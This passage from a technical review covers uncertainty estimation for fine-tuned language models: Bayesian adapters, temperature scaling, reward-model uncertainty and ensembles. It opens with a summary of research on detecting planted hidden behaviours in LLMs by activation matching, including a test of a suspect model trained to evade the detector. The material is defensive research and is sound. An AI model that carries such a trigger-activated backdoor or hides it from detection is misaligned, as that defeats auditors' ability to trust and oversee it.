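Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, turn the silence of the data to advantage. They take a suspect model and a second public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from a different family. They then fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

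Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

over the prompts x and the layers of the network, where h stands for the activations. Afterwards, they look for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ.

The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. Adapters trained on ordinary data also lack examples of the trigger, so they fail to remove a behaviour that is already in their backbone, and the adapted models continue to agree. Here, the missing examples leave the clean model without the hidden behaviour, so it differs from the suspect when the trigger appears.

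The test used a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. Across eight planted behaviours, the difference in activation direction on triggered prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't set off the behaviour, it was 0.5 to 33 standard deviations above that average. These similar prompts matter because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to come across one of them than the trigger itself.

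Haselhorst and colleagues also scored how close the method came to ranking the relevant groups first, with 1 being perfect. It scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the eight behaviours, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest score came from a model triggered by an arbitrary string of characters, which has few natural neighbours. The pool favoured the method somewhat, since the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, but they argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. They also trained a suspect model to stay close to the clean one, which hid the behaviour only when it also weakened it.

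The method takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run, far less than a full ensemble, because someone else has already done the second pretraining run. It still depends on that second model not having the hidden behaviour. If both models learned the behaviour from the same web text, their activations could match on triggered prompts as well as on ordinary ones.

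## Whether the cheap methods beat simpler calibration, and at what cost

Most questions contain no hidden trigger, and for these an operator mainly wants to know how far to trust each answer. Fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and making every prediction less confident by the same factor is a far simpler remedy than averaging over weights. Samplawski and colleagues tested whether Bayesian adapters improve on this remedy. They used text models from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2 to 8 billion weights that also accept images. Every method used rank-8 adapters, and the methods that average over weights drew ten settings of the weights for each prediction. They averaged the results over four random seeds.

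### Room for improvement

The researchers first asked how much a model can learn from the usual test datasets. They use "headroom" to mean the gap between a model's performance before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the headroom for models with 8 billion weights and ordinary adapters.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative log-likelihood before | Negative log-likelihood after |
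|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| WinoGrande, small | 51.1% | 76.0% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Logic circuits | 38.7% | 84.2% | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| Yes-or-no questions on medical scans | 78.9% | 89.2% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Matching a formula to a graph | 67.3% | 96.6% | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 50.2% | 51.3% | 1.75 | 4.76 |

ARC-Challenge leaves almost no room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. Another table in the same paper gives 91.2% as the accuracy after fine-tuning, so the figures for before and after may be swapped, but the gap is tiny either way. The model already answered most of the questions correctly, so fine-tuning could do little except change its confidence. The same is true of OpenBookQA and the easier school science questions, which appear in most papers on Bayesian adapters.

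Low headroom can also mean that the model learns too little from the training examples. On the mathematics questions, fine-tuning barely changed accuracy but made the model so overconfident that its negative log-likelihood nearly tripled. Fine-tuning produced a large gain on the logic circuits, but part of it may come from learning what the task was, because the original model did worse than guessing on these two-way questions.

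### Dividing by one number

The simple remedy is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score, or logit, ℓᵢ for each answer option i. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

An engineer finishes training the model, then chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a separate set of labelled examples. On a yes-or-no question where the logits differ by 4, the model's confidence is 98% with T = 1, 88% with T = 2 and 73% with T = 4. *C-LoRA* (2025), a paper on another adapter method, notes that changing T leaves the most probable answer the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

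The Laplace correction for a Bayesian last layer acts as a temperature that varies by input. It left an output of 4 at 98% confidence when the variance was zero and cut it to 80% when the variance was 18, while a single temperature of 2 gives 88% in both cases. If the test questions all resemble the training questions, the variance hardly changes and a single temperature has nearly the same effect. A Bayesian method should do better when some inputs are much less like the training data than others.

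The results on familiar tests fit this explanation. The next table gives the negative log-likelihood for the text model with 8 billion weights.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.350 | 0.833 |
| Ordinary adapter with temperature scaling | 0.221 | 0.277 |
| Ten adapters | 0.285 | 0.640 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.245 | 0.853 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.268 | 0.578 |
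| BLoB | 0.217 | 0.258 |
| ScalaBL | 0.210 | 0.264 |

Temperature scaling achieved nearly all the improvement of the best Bayesian methods and clearly beat an ensemble of ten adapters. BLoB's lead over temperature scaling on ARC-Challenge depended on model size. With 0.6 billion weights, BLoB scored 0.90 and temperature scaling scored 1.06 (lower is better). The gap was about 0.02 at each of the next three sizes, and with 14 billion weights temperature scaling led by 0.22 to 0.26.

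Temperature scaling had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that used labelled validation examples for calibration. Samplawski and colleagues applied it only to ordinary adapters, but it could also rescale BLoB's averaged prediction. Letting every method use the same labels would show more clearly what averaging adds.

### When training examples are scarce

WinoGrande has training sets of several sizes and the same test set for all of them, so it can show how the benefit changes with the amount of data. The table again shows negative log-likelihood for the model with 8 billion weights. A model that gave both options a 50% chance would score 0.69.

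| Training examples | Ordinary adapter | With temperature scaling | Ten adapters | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful with small training sets. Their benefit over an ordinary adapter is very large in that case, but it almost disappears with 10,234 examples, where the ordinary adapter does as well as BLoB.

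The case for BLoB is weaker when it is compared with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling had the lowest negative log-likelihood on the two smallest sets, and with 160 examples BLoB did worse on this measure than giving both options equal probability. BLoB did better on the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer and so penalizes extreme mistakes less than log-likelihood does. With 160 examples, BLoB was also about two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary adapter, a kind of gain that temperature scaling can't provide.

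The benchmark used 30,164 validation examples to choose the temperature for WinoGrande. A team with only 160 training examples wouldn't have that many in reserve, and if it did, it would train on most of them. But choosing a temperature doesn't require that much data. On the medical scans, a temperature chosen with 355 validation examples cut the negative log-likelihood from 0.98 to 0.27, about the same as BLoB's 0.28. On the mathematics questions, one chosen with 315 examples cut it from 4.76 to 1.14, compared with 1.22 for BLoB and 1.07 for ScalaBL. Temperature scaling is therefore a strong alternative to Bayesian adapters for a team that can set aside a few hundred labelled examples. A team with 160 examples in total would have to choose between training on them and using them for calibration.

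The benchmark's adapter ensemble also seems to have been trained at a disadvantage. Averaging the members' probabilities cannot give a higher negative log-likelihood than the members have on average, because −log p is convex. Yet on matching formulas to graphs, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 0.132, while a single ordinary adapter's was 0.092. The ensemble's members must therefore have been worse, on average, than the adapters trained alone, probably because of some difference in training. This makes it harder to trust the general finding that Bayesian adapters often beat adapter ensembles.

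### Unfamiliar questions and noisy scans

A temperature chosen on one dataset may not suit another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls this a major drawback for language models, which people use for many tasks, and proposes adjusting temperatures and model weights together during training.

The drawback was small in one of the benchmark's tests. The researchers trained the 0.6-billion-weight model and chose its temperature on OpenBookQA, then tested it on five other subjects.

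| Subject | Ordinary adapter | With temperature scaling | Ten adapters | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.78 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| Computer science | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Chemistry | 1.65 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| Mathematics | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Physics | 1.98 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.38 |

BLoB beat temperature scaling by at most 0.09, and did worse in computer science. Neither method was much use in physics, where equal probabilities for the four options would have scored 1.39. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a temperature might transfer less well to other kinds of task.

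As a harder test of unfamiliar inputs, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the medical scans, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a pixel brightness scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. Ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers even at the strongest noise, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and Training-Free Bayesianization were much less certain. Temperature scaling again did about as well as those four methods.

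This test measured the average entropy of wrong answers only, so a method could do well by lowering its confidence on every scan. A hospital would want uncertainty that separates wrong answers from right ones. On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling can't improve that separation, because dividing every logit difference by the same number doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. A hospital that sends the least confident 5% of answers to a radiologist would send the same ones with or without it. A Bayesian method can change the ranking because its correction differs between inputs. Calibration error and negative log-likelihood depend on confidence levels as well as ranking, so two methods with equal scores may flag different mistakes.

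### Choosing which examples to label

The benchmark's strongest evidence for Bayesian adapters comes from active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The task was to identify which of four formulas had produced a graph. Each method began with ten labelled examples. In every round, it trained an adapter from scratch, scored 1,000 random unlabelled examples and received labels for the ten with the highest scores. The score was mutual information for the methods that average over weights, and predictive entropy for ordinary adapters and temperature scaling.

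Every method that averages over weights, except Laplace-LoRA, reached a lower negative log-likelihood than the single-adapter methods. ScalaBL did especially well, perhaps because it treats so few parameters as random. The adapter ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization were also strong. BLoB did about as well as dropout, although it usually did far better than dropout on the familiar tests. The ranking on calibration tests therefore doesn't reliably predict which method chooses examples well.

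But each method both chose its examples and made the predictions that the researchers scored. A method that copes better with a small training set would get a lower negative log-likelihood even if it chose examples at random. Asghari and colleagues separated the two effects in their reward-model experiment by including an online version that chose answers at random, and the same control would help here. Temperature scaling has a further disadvantage because it needs labelled validation examples when the aim is to save labels.

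### Running time and memory

Fine-tuning typically took 5 to 20 minutes per run for all the methods. The larger computational burden comes afterwards, because it recurs with every question.

| Method | Work beyond one ordinary fine-tuning run | Passes through the backbone per question |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Choosing one number | 1 |
| BLoB and ScalaBL | Learning the spread during the same run | 10 |
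| Training-Free Bayesianization | A search for the noise level | 10 |
| Ten adapters | Nine more runs | 10 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Estimating the curvature | 1, plus derivatives |

The methods that draw ten settings were all much slower than a single adapter, and none was significantly faster than the others. Their peak memory was about the same as a single adapter's because they evaluate the ten settings one after another.

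Laplace-LoRA doesn't need repeated passes through the backbone, but it was slower than an ordinary adapter and used far more memory than any other method. The gap widened as models grew. To compute its derivatives, it has to keep intermediate results that an ordinary prediction can discard. The paper that introduced it reported only 1% to 5% more memory, but that was during fine-tuning, while this benchmark measured prediction. Samplawski and colleagues regard the memory demand and uneven results as serious obstacles to using Laplace-LoRA on larger models.

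More careful sampling of the posterior may improve the results, but it takes more computation. In *Robust Langevin Sampling*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that the random errors in adapter gradients are occasionally very large. Their sampler takes a kind of median of three gradient estimates and adds a limited correction from a fourth, so each step needs at least four estimates. They report accuracy and uncertainty estimates that match or beat those of leading methods.

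### Comparing uncertain reward models

Reward models need a different kind of test, because what matters is whether the model can tell which of two answers is better and when it is unsure. *RewardUQ* compares four designs:

- twenty heads on a frozen backbone, each with two layers of 128 units;
- eight rank-16 adapters, each with its own linear head;
- a language model trained directly on the comparisons, with twenty random patterns of dropout before its last layer;
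- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone.

The researchers trained each design on three collections of 62,000 to 273,000 human or AI preference comparisons and evaluated it on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The backbones were either general Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights or Skywork models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout take more computation to train, so the researchers tested them only on backbones with up to 4 billion weights.

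Each reward model gives every answer a score with an interval around it. The researchers call a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and let CT and CF be the numbers of those that are confident. Their ranking score is

CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT)

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, all divided by the total number of predictions. The main results use α = 0.2. The table applies the score to two models from an example in the paper, each making 110 predictions.

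| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 40 | 70 |
| Right but unsure | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong but confident | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong and unsure | 8 | 5 |
| Score with α = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with α = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Score with α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

The benchmark's usual setting clearly favours B, which has 30 more confident right predictions and three more confident wrong ones. In practice, A is the better choice if one confident mistake does more than ten times as much harm as one confident right prediction does good. That may well be the case for a developer who wants a warning against over-optimised answers.

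The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the twenty heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three collections. All four designs had fairly similar calibration.

The backbone mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. On general Qwen3 models, the two designs with a frozen backbone did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training can change the features. The frozen designs did much better on the Skywork models. A head can only use distinctions that are easy to extract from the features, and general pretraining does little to organize features by how much people like an answer. The researchers suggest that much earlier work on uncertain reward models would have had better results with a backbone already trained for the task.

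Better features raise accuracy and can make the heads' confidence more useful, but they also move more of the learning into the backbone, whose uncertainty the method ignores. A head on a Skywork model estimates how uncertain the reward is after a small further adjustment, while whatever the backbone learned from 26 million comparisons enters as a point estimate. If those comparisons led the backbone to overrate long answers, for example, twenty heads could all start from features that favour length.

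The linear head's lead also depends partly on the width of the intervals. Its intervals extend half a standard deviation either way, while those for the heads and dropout extend two. To save computation, the researchers also dropped the factor p(1 − p) from the linear head's precision matrix. That factor is never more than 0.25, so without it the training data count at least four times as much, and the standard deviation is at most about half as large in directions the data cover well. Narrower intervals produce more confident predictions, both right and wrong. The researchers rejected settings with poor calibration, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. They didn't use the reward models to train a language model, so the ranking doesn't show which design best prevents over-optimisation.

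### The ensemble that neither benchmark includes

The ensembles in both benchmarks consist of heads or adapters on one backbone, not separately pretrained networks, so neither benchmark measures how much a full ensemble would have added. Separate pretraining did help in the T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

A full ensemble of ten networks would take no longer to run than averaging over ten adapter settings, but it would need more storage and, above all, more pretraining. The Delphi models, which include repeated runs with up to 9.7 billion weights, would allow a direct comparison between several adapters on one backbone and one adapter on each of several backbones.

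The expense of pretraining also depends on what else the developer could have done with the same computation. Instead of one large model, a developer could train several smaller ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two choices in two ways. Training cost grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text, so four models with a billion weights each cost as much as

- one model with 4 billion weights trained on the same amount of text, or
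- one model with 2 billion weights trained on twice as much.

The first alternative also takes about as much compute to run as the four small models, and the second takes about half as much. In either case, the ensemble predicts better only if pooling its members helps more than making a single model larger. The larger model was usually better on ordinary web text, but some ensembles were already better on specialised material such as music, where separate runs disagree more.

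Ensembles compare better with a single larger model when a developer runs out of new text and has to train on the same text repeatedly. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on a fixed collection of 100 million word fragments for up to 40 passes. A single model with 85 million weights improved for roughly the first ten passes, then overfitted and got worse on new text. An ensemble of four such models beat one model of twice the width, which had as many weights as the four combined and took the same compute to train. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower per fragment, which means it gave the correct next fragment about 17% more probability on a typical prediction. Across six model shapes and sizes, the ensemble's loss was between 0.12 and 0.20 lower than the single larger model's.

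Their theory, like the simple model behind the case for separate pretraining, splits a network's error into a part that all the members share and a part that differs between them. With repeated training, the differing part grows while the shared part stays bounded. Averaging four members removes three-quarters of the differing part, so the ensemble can train for longer before it gets worse. Experiments with up to 20 language models supported the theory, as the part of the loss that averaging can reduce fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of members.

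The researchers trained these tiny models without weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, and its absence may have hurt the larger single models most. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gain. Its single models used carefully tuned regularisation, but ensembles of independently trained models still reached a lower loss on the same fixed data than scaling up a single model could. Training several separate backbones may therefore be the best use of computation for a developer short of text, even one who doesn't need uncertainty estimates.

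Neither study of repeated text tested calibration, the detection of wrong answers or the choice of examples to label. Neither compared the smaller backbones with a single large one that has several adapters. A developer may also not want to run several models for every question. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that a distilled model one-eighth the size of the ensemble kept 83% of the improvement in loss, but a model trained only on the ensemble's average prediction does not learn how much the ensemble's members disagree.
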